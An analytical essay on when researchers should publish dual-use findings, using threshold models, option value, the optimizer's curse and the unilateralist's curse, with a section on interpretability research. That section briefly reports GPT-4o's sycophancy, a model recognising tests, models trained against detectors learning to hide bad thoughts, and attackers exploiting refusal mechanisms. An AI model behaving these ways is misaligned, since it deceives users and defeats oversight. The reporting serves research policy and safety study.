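The comparison with *R* is right if the researcher knows *R* and is very unsure of the two thresholds. The rule changes if she knows the thresholds and is unsure of *R*. Suppose she knows that *P* is 50 and *D* is 100. Without her paper, the outcome is good if *R* turns out to be at least 50/100 = 0.5. With it, *R* has to be at least:

(*P* − *x*)/(*D* − *y*)

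For the paper with *x* = 1 and *y* = 4, that is 49/96, or about 0.51. Publishing it has made a good outcome harder to reach, even though it easily passed the earlier test. In this version, publishing helps only if *x*/*y* is greater than *P*/*D*.

The two rules differ because a small paper affects the outcome only when the outcome is close. If *P* is 50 and *R* turns out to be 0.1, things go badly whatever the researcher does. Her paper matters only if *R* turns out to be about 0.5, and in that case four units of ordinary dangerous research would have come with two units of protection. A researcher who thinks the world needs a much better ratio than it has should therefore judge her own papers by the ratio it needs.

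The simple rule needs a similar correction for luck. Suppose that 20 units of protection are needed, and that the amount the world's research will produce before the danger arrives is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. The chance of reaching 20 is about 16%. A paper with *x* = 1 and *y* = 10 has exactly the world's ratio, so by the simple rule it makes no difference. But it uses up a tenth of the remaining research, and with it some of the opportunities for a lucky breakthrough. The mean stays at 10, the standard deviation falls to about 9.5, and the chance of success falls to under 15%. If the mean were above 20, the smaller standard deviation would raise the chance of success instead.

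The rule can also mislead someone who expects to write more papers. Suppose the rest of the world produces 1 protective and 10 dangerous units a year, and the researcher usually adds 2 of each. One year she has a result with *x* = 1.8 protective units and *y* = 12 dangerous ones. Its ratio of protection to danger is 0.15, which is higher than the world's 0.1. But publishing it brings the danger forward by a year, in which she and everyone else would have produced 3 units of protection. That is more than the 1.8 her result adds, so she should withhold it. Including her own future work in *R* fixes this, but it is slightly circular, because what she publishes in future depends on the same rule.

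One theorist rejected the ratio rule as a sufficient guide because a better ratio may still not be good enough. Raising protection from 10 units to 10.6 does not help if the world needs 50. The model also assumes that any unit of protective knowledge can replace any other. If protection requires solving five separate problems, a second solution to the first may add nothing. Counting units is more reasonable if each result shortens the remaining work by about the same amount, whatever else people discover.

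A very pessimistic researcher might want delay because it gives something outside the model, such as an international agreement, more time to help. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year, independent of the research, that such an event removes the danger. The paper with *y* = 4 brings the danger forward by 0.4 years. If *P* is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50, the paper does more harm than good when that annual chance is above about 3.7%.

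Publication can also change *R*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when AI developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability and so make less progress on safety before reaching the next. Competition also draws people away from safety work. If publishing the paper with *y* = 4 made rivals hurry, and this lowered *R* from 0.1 to 0.09, total protection would be 1 + 0.09 × 96 = 9.64 units, compared with 10 if the paper had not been published.

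*R* may fall for other reasons. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that automating AI research could speed up capabilities work more than safety work, because safety is harder to measure. If *R* fell to 0.04, the paper with *y* = 20 would pass the simple test, since 1 − 0.04 × 20 = +0.2. It seems perverse for a researcher to be less strict because the world is worse. The rule with known thresholds avoids this problem because *P*/*D* doesn't depend on how badly everyone else is doing.

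### The argument over interpretability research

Interpretability is the study of how AI models work inside. Many researchers hope it will let people detect when a model is deceiving them, or correct its behaviour directly. But understanding a system also tends to make it easier to improve. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* gives the example of DeepMind's Chinchilla project, which found a better way to balance a model's size against the available computing power and used it to train a model that beat its competitors. The project studied how performance changes with scale rather than a model's inner workings, so it supports the general point more than the specific worry about interpretability.

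In 2023, several interpretability researchers debated in public whether their field should keep publishing. The discussion's organisers concluded that there was no general answer. They recommended publishing work widely if it had little potential to improve capabilities, and showing riskier work to a few trusted people first.

They also warned against being reassured by interpretability's harmless record. The field had contributed to very few improvements in AI, but perhaps only because it was not yet good enough to be useful for anything. The tools that would help most with safety would probably also help most with capabilities. Most of the effect would come from a few important papers, so five harmless minor papers are weak evidence that the next major one will be harmless.

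Some researchers thought any insight would mostly help capabilities, since more people work on them than on safety and the problems are easier. Others replied that one more way to improve a model may not matter if many already exist, while a single workable idea could matter a great deal to a hard safety problem. They disagree about *m*, and the number of people who might use a result for each purpose doesn't settle it, because what counts is how much further the result gets them.

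Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, argued for more secrecy. He supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should be done "in the open indefinitely" (quoted in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*). He thought researchers should keep their understanding private if it could significantly advance AI capabilities. He guessed that the field was still far from such insights and that closing it early would slow its growth, but he expected dangerous insights to come before the field had succeeded. He hoped researchers in different organisations would share work with each other and promise not to use it to advance capabilities.

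*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay from the same year, argues against the general practice of withholding safety research. It argues that secrecy isolates safety researchers from each other and from the people building advanced AI, and that the resulting delay is too small to justify this. MIRI had kept most of its results private by default since 2018. The essay quotes an insider who thought MIRI had been too cautious and had lacked the evidence to justify its caution.

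In the threshold model, withholding the paper with *y* = 20 raises protection from 9 units to 10. But if a habit of secrecy slows everyone's protective research by a tenth, *R* falls to 0.09 and protection returns to 9. The habit could still be worthwhile if it withheld several papers as harmful as that one. The essay doesn't estimate how much secrecy slows safety research, and it leaves readers to judge how much delay secrecy achieves.

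The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied that people should weigh each case separately. He gave an example in which he thinks staying silent is clearly better. Suppose an idea is so central that anyone building advanced AI will have to discover it. A safety researcher can work on the idea privately, wait for somebody else to publish it, and then discuss it freely. This works if the safety research can be finished quickly once the idea is public. But if the research needs many people for several years, waiting uses up time they need.

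### The H3 architecture

The one concrete case in the debate was research at Anthropic on "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern. When a word appears again in a text, an induction head finds what followed it earlier and makes the same continuation more likely. In December 2022, other researchers drew on this work when designing an architecture called H3.

Most language models use attention, which compares each word in a text with the others. The computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length, so a text 100 times as long takes 10,000 times as much. H3 instead uses a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text. Its computation grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the length, so going from 1,000 words to 100,000 would take about 167 times as much.

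*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judged that H3 and a related design probably wouldn't bring advanced AI much closer and were unlikely to become the state of the art. But the case showed that the worry was more than theoretical, and the post concluded that most good interpretability research should not be published. That conclusion is broad, given that the post did not expect the architecture to matter. Critics pointed out that earlier improvements credited to interpretability had not lasted as models grew.

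More recent work suggests that induction heads may have helped capability research more through a test called associative recall than through H3. In this test, a model must retrieve an item when given the cue that went with it. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) credits the induction-heads paper with introducing the task, and says it became popular as a way to assess new architectures with little compute. According to *Retrievit* (2026), such tests let researchers try designs quickly without training full-sized models.

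People still use them on designs of this family. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a standard attention model, a recurrent model and a mixture of the two on recall and related tasks. It predicts from theory that the purely recurrent model should struggle with recall because its running summary has a limited size, and the test results matched this prediction. Adding attention is a way around this problem.

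Only part of this counts against the induction-heads paper. *Retrievit* cites uses of associative recall from 2014 and 2016, so architecture researchers already had a version of the test. The induction-heads paper made the test more popular and gave a reason to think it mattered for language models, so its *m* for the dangerous side was above zero but well below one.

### What interpretability has contributed since

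Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks the field has clearly improved AI models, citing H3 as one example. He is less satisfied with its record on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internal workings to do this. Potts still expects interpretability to help with safety in the long run, but in August 2025 he had no success story to cite.

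This seems to undermine the ratio rule's verdict on interpretability, because interpretability has already made its dangerous contribution, while its protective one is still mostly a hope. A researcher can still count the hoped-for protection at its expected value, but needs some support for the probability assigned to it, and the protection has to arrive before the danger does.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to safety problems it could test on current ones. It cites Anthropic's work on a model that could recognise when it was being tested, where simple steering (adjusting a model's internal activity to change its behaviour) worked better than more complicated methods. If simple tools are enough for much of safety work, researchers may not need the deep understanding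 that worried people in 2023.

In other projects, the protective and dangerous parts are harder to separate. Adebayo (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, reports that his company built interpretability into training and produced a model competitive with open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This contradicts one argument for openness from 2023, which was that making a model more interpretable usually makes it weaker, so few capability researchers would want the methods. The result helps anyone who wants people to use interpretable models, but it also means that *y* for such a method may be large.

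Goodfire's *intentional design* proposes using interpretability to guide what a model learns during training. But *goodfire and training on interpretability* warns that this could destroy the protection interpretability offers. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds bad thoughts, the model may learn to have them in a form the detector misses. Goodfire's method seems to work differently, by choosing which parts of each training update to apply, but the second paper leaves open whether that avoids the problem. If it doesn't, using a published safety tool this way could make *x* negative.

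Recent work also pays more attention to deliberate misuse, which was not the main worry in 2023. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that an attacker who learns how a model refuses dangerous requests can write requests that don't trigger the refusal, and that methods for correcting a model's factual errors can also insert false information. They recommend working with a model's developer to fix a weakness before publishing a detailed analysis of it, and sometimes not publishing the analysis at all. But they oppose restricting interpretability research in general, because openness lets others check the research and find failures.

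*Position* (2026) warns that governments or companies could use alignment methods for censorship, but it too opposes halting the research, because badly aligned models already harm people. Both works make a reasonable case for continuing the research, but they don't show that any particular paper should be public. That depends on how much the paper adds to the danger and how much it adds to the protection.

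*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) shows why a single *x* may not be enough. A technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more closely protects people from a system with aims of its own, but also helps a user with bad aims. The paper proposes research into methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone such fine control, and recommends that technical alignment papers normally include a short assessment of dual-use risks.

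Such an assessment would need a separate *x* and *y* for each danger. Suppose a technique for better control reduces the chance of a takeover by 0.3 percentage points and increases the chance of a catastrophic attack by 0.1 points. If the two outcomes would be equally bad, the technique is worth publishing, with a net benefit of 0.2 points. A researcher who treated it as pure protection would overestimate that benefit by half.

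## How uncertainty should change the decision

A researcher who has put a number on every quantity in the comparison will usually have picked each one from a wide range. She may think the chance of a race is between 10% and 30%, and have only a rough idea of how much her result adds to what others would find. Often this uncertainty shouldn't change her decision at all, even though it seems like a reason for caution.

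In the running example, publishing is worth 1 + *m*(20 − 120*r*) and withholding is worth 0. Suppose *m* is 0.3 and *r* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Publishing is worth 3.4 if *r* is 0.1 and −3.8 if it is 0.3, for an average of −0.2, the same as if she were certain that *r* was 0.2. Someone who is risk-neutral, caring only about expected value, can therefore ignore the width of the range and treat the chance of a race as 20%, whether that estimate comes from good records or from guesswork.

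### When two uncertain numbers are linked

Averages can mislead her if she is also unsure of *m*, because the formula multiplies *m* by *r*. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two numbers are uncorrelated. Otherwise the two differ by the covariance, which is positive when *m* and *r* tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Writing m̄ and r̄ for the averages, the expected value of publishing is:

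*k* + m̄[*b* − (*b* + *c*)r̄] − (*b* + *c*) × cov(*m*, *r*)

Suppose *m* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and *r* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Each possible *m* is 0.2 away from its average and each possible *r* is 0.1 away, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 if they always rise together and −0.02 if they always move in opposite directions. The last term is then 120 × 0.02 = 2.4 units, one way or the other:

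| How *m* and *r* are related | Possible values of publishing | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.8, 5, −0.6 or −7 | −0.2 |
| Rise together | 1.8 or −7 | −2.6 |
| Move in opposite directions | 5 or −0.6 | +2.2 |

The ranges and averages of *m* and *r* are the same in every row, yet the decision changes. Even a weak link between *m* and *r* can change it. If she thinks there is a 55% chance that they lie on opposite sides of their averages, publishing is slightly better.

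The direction of the link between *m* and *r* depends on what she is unsure about. If she doesn't know how crowded her field is, a crowded field would mean that others will soon find the result (a low *m*) and that a race is likely (a high *r*), which favours publishing. If she doesn't know how surprising her result is, a very surprising one would be hard for others to find and more likely to set off a race, which favours silence.

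The same problem can arise with other pairs of numbers. Suppose *m* is 0.3, *r* is still 0.1 or 0.3, and the race harm *c* is 50 or 150 instead of a known 100. Publishing is worth −0.2 if *r* and *c* are independent, but −1.7 if the race is more destructive when it is more likely.

### What waiting is worth

If the researcher expects to learn more, waiting may be better than publishing now or never publishing, because she can usually publish later but can't take back a publication. In the earlier case where *m* is 0.3, suppose that in a year she will know whether *r* is 0.1 or 0.3. She can then publish if it is 0.1, which is worth 3.4, and withhold the result if it is 0.3, which is worth 0. Before subtracting the loss from delay, waiting is worth (3.4 + 0)/2 = 1.7, compared with −0.2 for publishing now and 0 for never publishing.

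Economists developed this idea for decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered choices that would permanently destroy a natural environment. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

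This is consistent with the earlier result about averages, which applies to a researcher who must choose now or will learn nothing by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, uses the example of a tract of land that people can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and by the second period they know which use is better. Option value is the average value of the best choice once they know, minus the value of the choice that looks best on average beforehand. In the publication example, that is 1.7 − 0 = 1.7. Option value can't be negative, because people can always ignore what they learn.

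Waiting can be better than publishing now even when publishing now has a positive expected value. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25. Publishing now is worth 5.2 or −2, an average of 1.6. Waiting is worth 5.2/2 = 2.6, because she would publish only if *r* turned out to be 0.05. The extra 1.0 comes from a 50% chance of avoiding a loss of 2. The size of the good outcome doesn't affect this difference, because she would publish in that case anyway. Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in work on business investment.

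Bernanke (1980) concluded in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when putting it off would cost more than the expected value of what the firm would learn. In the last example, suppose a year's delay would waste 3 of the 5.2 units. Waiting is then worth only 2.2/2 = 1.1, so she should publish now and get 1.6. The information would still be useful to her if she waited, but not useful enough to justify the delay. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning to someone who has already chosen to wait from the net value of waiting in order to learn.

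She must also be able to learn something by waiting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists this as a requirement alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Her information will rarely be perfect, so in the example with payoffs of 3.4 and −3.8, suppose that next year's evidence about the race will be right 80% of the time. If it points to a low *r*, publishing will be worth 0.8 × 3.4 − 0.2 × 3.8 = 1.96. There is an even chance that it will point that way, so waiting is worth 0.98, compared with 1.7 if the evidence were perfect. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 0.26. A researcher who proposes to wait should be able to name what she expects to find out, when, and which answer would make her publish, because if no answer would, she has decided never to publish.

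### Silence can be irreversible too

Deaths among patients who go without a withheld treatment are as irreversible as deaths from an attack. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how two kinds of irreversibility can favor opposite decisions. In its example, a government can spend $2 billion, which it can't recover, to stop a pollutant that lingers in the environment. The pollutant does $20 of damage per ton each year. In ten years, that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability.

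If 2% of a pollutant disappears each year, acting at once is better than never acting by about $500 million. Waiting ten years is better still, by about $87 million, because the government may find that it doesn't need to spend the money. If only 1% disappears each year, the damage done during the wait lasts longer, and acting at once is better than waiting by $162 million. Similarly, a researcher has less reason to wait to publish if people need her result to start building a defence that will take years.

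A thief might also take the result during the year of waiting and use it only for harm. At *m* = 0.3 and an average *r* of 0.2, the expected loss from a theft is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, with no offsetting benefit. If the chance of theft is 10%, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.7 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.93. At about 25%, waiting is no better than publishing at once. Never publishing wouldn't protect her from the thief unless she also destroyed her notes.

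Someone else may also publish first. If rivals would find the result at a rate of 0.2 a year, there is an 18% chance that after a year the researcher will no longer be able to decide whether it is released.

The argument for keeping options open is simplest when the choice is all or nothing. It has exceptions when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much of a paper to release. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who are very unwilling to let their wellbeing vary over time.

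### When a typical harm is far below the average harm

When people are asked how much harm a misuse would do, they tend to give a typical figure, such as the median, which the true harm is as likely to exceed as to fall below. Calculating expected value requires the mean, which may be many times the median when the harm could be a few deaths or a million.

A common way to describe such wide uncertainty is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal bell curve. It suits someone who is unsure whether her estimate is right to within a factor of ten. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median:

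| σ | Range with a 90% chance of containing the truth | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 of the median to 5 times the median | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1/27 to 27 times | 7.4 |
| 3 | 1/140 to 140 times | 90 |

The "most likely" harm, where the curve peaks, is even more misleading than the median. At σ = 2 it is about 1/55 of the median and about 1/400 of the mean. Harms greater than the mean have a 16% chance but account for 84% of the expected harm. The worst 1% of outcomes alone account for 37% of it.

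In the running example, suppose 100 is the researcher's median for *c*, and σ is 2. The mean is then 739. At *m* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, publishing is worth 1 + 0.3(18 − 73.9) = −15.8, compared with 3.4 when *c* was taken to be 100.

The same correction applies to benefits. If 20 was her median for *b*, with the same σ, its mean is 148 and publishing is worth about +18.7. With *k* left out, the break-even probability is still one in six, because the harm and the benefit have grown by the same factor. Using the mean for the harm and the median for the benefit makes publication look worse than it is, and the reverse mistake makes it look better.

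Harm and benefit may have different spreads. A treatment can't cure more patients than have the disease, but an epidemic can spread far beyond the people an attacker targeted. Harm has a limit too, because the population is finite. If harm is lognormally distributed with σ = 2, capping it at 100 times the median lowers the mean from 7.4 to 5.6 times the median. Because so much of the expected harm comes from rare outcomes, a researcher will usually learn more by asking how bad things could get, and how likely that is, than by refining her estimate of the harm from a typical misuse.

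### Extreme estimates from thin evidence

This way of thinking can produce enormous estimates from almost no evidence. Suppose a researcher uses a speculative chain of reasoning to estimate a huge harm. If she admits that she might be wrong by a factor of 27, the arithmetic multiplies her estimate by 7.4. The same could happen with a speculative benefit. Before doing this arithmetic, she should ask how much to believe the original estimate.

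*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be the one with the largest upward error. If three options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With ten options, it will average 1.54.

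The problem shrinks when the options really differ. If their true values are −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper put it at 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected.)

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

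A researcher comparing full publication, a delay and three kinds of redaction should expect the option with the highest estimated value to be somewhat worse than estimated. The same problem can arise with a single proposal if she goes ahead only when her estimate is positive. Suppose the true value of publishing is 0 and her estimates have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. She will publish half the time, and when she does, she will expect an average gain of about 8 although the true gain is 0.

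A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the danger with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels have random errors, and the highest is 60. Someone who chooses the box with the highest label gets 45 coins when they could have had 50.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what a person would have expected before doing the analysis. The prior is often a base rate, such as the average effect of similar projects. In the simplest case, with normally distributed values and errors:

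corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior

α = 1/(1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

titotal's blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* applies this to imaginary charities whose true effects average 0 lives saved, with a standard deviation of 100. For well-evidenced charities, whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 50, α is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For speculative charities, whose errors have a standard deviation of 200, α is 0.2 and the same estimate becomes 50. In simulations with 15 charities of each kind, a speculative charity had the highest uncorrected estimate 93% of the time, usually wrongly. After correction, a well-evidenced charity came first 90% of the time.

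The correction can overwhelm the effect of a wide range. Suppose the median harm among papers comparable to the researcher's is 1 unit, and a quick analysis suggests that hers would do 100. The analysis could be badly wrong, with σ = 2. If she ignored the other papers, she would put the expected harm at 739. Applying Smith and Winkler's formula to the logarithms and then converting back to a mean gives 739^α, which depends on how much harm varies among comparable papers:

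| σ of harm among comparable papers | α | Expected harm of this paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 97 |

Nobody has measured that variation for dangerous research, and Ben-Haim raises the general question of where priors should come from. The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Most scientific papers do no harm, but they are a poor guide to the few that explain how to make a virus spread. A narrower group will contain few papers, so a clean record among them proves little. If fifty such papers each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a 61% chance that none did.

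titotal lists further difficulties. Estimates often share the same mistakes, which makes the curse weaker than the simple formula implies. If errors are occasionally enormous, the curse is stronger, but if true effects are occasionally enormous, it is weaker. A comment on *The best cause will disappoint you* quotes a 2011 argument from GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that people can rarely make the adjustment sensibly with an explicit formula, and that most who try don't adjust nearly enough.

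A larger estimate may even be less credible than a smaller one. In a discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, one participant cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on cases in which extreme performance is a sign of unreliability. If some of a researcher's methods are much worse than others, an extreme estimate suggests that she used one of the bad ones.

If all her estimates are equally reliable and have the same prior, the correction lowers the high ones without changing their order, so it won't help her choose among forms of publication. It can still change whether the best form is better than withholding the result. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues similarly that the right correction in experiments depends on whether the goal is to pick the best option or to know how good the chosen one is.

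### Choosing without probabilities

Some researchers will say that any probability they gave would be made up. One reason is that they can't list everything that might happen. Smithson, in *Unknowns in Dual-Use Dilemmas*, points out that a person who knows nothing about the possibilities may give each the same probability, so her answer depends on how she divides them up. In a race between three greyhounds, she would give each a one-third chance of winning, but if ties are possible there are seven outcomes, and each gets a seventh.

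People also give a possible cause more weight when someone lists it than when it falls under "anything else". Smithson suggests using this bias. One group of experts could estimate the chance that a project has any harmful consequence, while another estimates the chance of each consequence on a list, plus a catch-all for the rest. The first group's estimate should be lower than the second group's total, and the two would give a reasonable range.

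Decision theorists also have rules that don't use probabilities. For the researcher, publishing is worth +3.4 if *r* is 0.1 and −3.8 if *r* is 0.3, while withholding the result is worth 0. Suppose she refuses to say which value of *r* is more likely.

Under **maximin**, she compares the worst outcome of each choice and picks the least bad. The worst outcome is −3.8 if she publishes and 0 if she stays silent, so she stays silent. She would do the same even if the good outcome were worth 3,400.

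Under **minimax regret**, she picks the option with the smaller worst-case regret, meaning how much worse off she could be than if she had chosen the other option. If she publishes and *r* is 0.3, her regret is 3.8. If she stays silent and *r* is 0.1, it is 3.4. Silence is slightly better, but she would publish if the good outcome were worth 4. With two choices and two possible states of the world, this rule always gives the same answer as treating the states as equally likely, so it hardly avoids relying on probabilities.

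Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result of minimax regret. Suppose she could launch the paper with a huge publicity campaign, which would be worth 4.5 if *r* is 0.1 and −9 if it is 0.3. The greatest possible regret is now 9 for the campaign, 4.5 for silence and still 3.8 for an ordinary paper. Under this rule she should now publish the ordinary paper, although the only change is that a more reckless option is available.

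Maximin works only if silence is safe, though it seems suited to dangerous research because it guards against disaster. Suppose there is one chance in a million that silence would leave people without a defence against a natural epidemic, a loss of 4. The worst result of silence is now −4, slightly worse than the −3.8 for publishing, so under maximin she must publish, however unlikely the epidemic is. If either choice could end in the same catastrophe, she can't use maximin to choose between them, even if one makes the catastrophe a thousand times more likely.

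### Precaution

The strongest forms of the precautionary principle have a similar problem. A version that forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe would forbid both publication and silence when either might cause one. *The Precautionary Principle* quotes a weaker version from Australia's national strategy for sustainable development, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A researcher who uses expected value can agree with that, since she counts a harm even if it has only a 5% chance of happening. Clarke (2009), in *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle*, thinks weak versions may be suitable for regulating new technology but differ little from cost-benefit analysis.

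In *Precautionary Principle*, Munthe (2020) says the ethical debate about the principle has moved on quickly from its early scepticism and scorn. Some versions of the principle concern evidence and procedure, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists reversing the burden of proof as one of these. Reversing the burden has some appeal when the person making the judgment would gain from publishing, but somebody still has to decide how much proof is enough.

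Suppose a ban on a research project would remove all risk of misuse. Smithson shows that an official who insists on a ban unless the odds against misuse are at least 10 to 1 must think the loss from banning harmless research is no more than 1/11 of the difference between the best outcome and the worst. At 100 to 1, the loss can be no more than 1/101 of that difference. Officials who say that bans gravely damage science but set thresholds this strict are contradicting themselves, unless they think misuse would be far worse.

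A researcher can check her own caution the same way. Ignoring *k*, she should publish if the odds against a race are better than *c* to *b*, which is 5 to 1 in the running example. If she demands odds of 100 to 1 but still puts the harm of a race at 100, she is valuing her paper's benefit at 1 instead of 20.

Smithson addresses this by adding regulation as an option between freedom and prohibition. Suppose unrestricted research is worth 1 without misuse (the best outcome) and 0 with it (the worst), regulated research is worth 0.99 without misuse and 0.1 with it, and a ban is worth 0.6933 either way. The official should then leave research unrestricted if the odds against misuse are better than 10 to 1, ban it if they are worse than 2 to 1, and regulate it in between. This lets the official be cautious about small risks and still believe that a ban would do a lot of damage.

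### Should a researcher be risk-averse?

A researcher who trusts her probabilities may still object to valuing a gamble at its average. Douglas gives the example of a finding with a 50% chance of a good use worth 100 and, independently, a 50% chance of a bad use worth −100. Publishing has an expected value of 0, the same as silence, but it also has a 25% chance of ending at −100. Many people would say she should not publish.

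Douglas doesn't settle whether they are right, but he would let a sound argument for risk aversion enter the calculation as a weight, as he does with responsibility for misuse. In the running example with *m* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, publishing has a 90% chance of gaining 7 and a 10% chance of losing 29:

0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 29 = 3.4

If losses count double, the total falls to 0.5. She should withhold the paper if she weights losses more than about 2.2 times as heavily as equal gains.

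Part of the case for such a weight may double-count the harm. A disaster that kills a million people may be more than a thousand times as bad as one that kills a thousand, because it could also destroy hospitals and governments, but those further harms belong in *c*. Risk aversion proper is the reluctance to gamble that remains after she has counted everything that makes the disaster bad.

One argument against that reluctance is that many researchers face such choices, and their good and bad results tend to average out. If 100 papers like hers each had an independent 10% chance of losing 29, together they would have only about a 0.2% chance of doing more harm than good. The researchers would do more good by following expected value than by each avoiding the risk.

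This is a good reply for ordinary laboratory accidents, which are mostly unrelated to one another. It is much weaker for a race, because the same race could make all 100 papers harmful. There is then a 10% chance of losing 2,900 units at once, and publishing more papers doesn't spread the risk. The expected value is still 340, so a risk-neutral person would publish them all, but she could no longer defend that choice by saying that luck evens out.

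Risk aversion can favour publishing. Suppose that if a researcher withholds her paper, there is a 10% chance of a natural epidemic that would do 100 units of harm. Publishing would prevent the epidemic but would certainly lead to minor misuse that does 11 units of harm. Withholding has the lower expected harm, 10 units against 11. A risk-averse researcher might still publish, accepting a certain small loss to avoid the chance of a much larger one, as people do when they buy insurance.

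## When other researchers hold or could reach the same result

A researcher who has corrected her own estimates as well as she can may still belong to a group that publishes too much. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a team working on an HIV vaccine that accidentally creates an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help others develop defences or build a weapon. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

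When several researchers hold a result and each can publish it alone, it comes out if any one of them thinks it should. The person with the most favourable opinion of publishing therefore decides for everyone, and harmful results are published too often even if nobody is selfish or careless. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

### The most favourable estimate decides

Suppose publishing a result has a true value of −1, and five researchers who have the result each estimate that value independently. Each estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each researcher publishes if her estimate is positive.

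Each researcher wrongly favours publication only if her error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five get it right is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one publishes. In general, if each of *N* researchers has a probability *p* of wrongly favouring publication, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Researchers who have the result | Chance that a result worth −1 comes out | Chance that a result worth +1 stays private |
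|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82% | Almost 0 |
| 20 | 97% | Almost 0 |

These researchers underestimate the result as often as they overestimate it, but one researcher's underestimate doesn't stop a colleague from going ahead. The average of their five estimates would be a good guide, but whether anyone goes ahead depends on the highest, which is on average 1.16 above the truth. The arithmetic is the same as in the optimizer's curse, except that here several people judge one option instead of one person judging several. Bostrom and colleagues compare this situation to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

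Requiring everyone's consent replaces the problem with its opposite. If five co-authors must all agree before publishing a paper that is truly worth +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one blocks it.

The paper's clearest historical example is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did. He imported a dozen or two, partly for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues are less sure what to think of *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it in 1979 to challenge nuclear secrecy. Probably only four governments had known the mechanism, and all four had chosen to keep it secret.

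### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position follow a "principle of conformity". Someone who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, enough that the group no longer acts too often. The same applies to someone who could block a step alone. They describe three ways to comply.

**Sharing information.** The researchers can show each other their evidence and reasoning. If the five in the example averaged their estimates and acted on the average, they would publish the harmful paper only 1.3% of the time. But people who have made the same discovery may not know about each other, and asking around may reveal it. Even people who have seen all the same evidence can still disagree.

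**Adjusting one's own estimate.** A careful bidder in an auction offers less than she thinks the item is worth, because she will win only if everyone else thinks it is worth less. Similarly, a researcher can ask what her result would be worth if her estimate were the most favourable in the group. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a case where true values average 0, and both the true values and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. In a group of two, each researcher should publish only if her estimate is above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold is 1.

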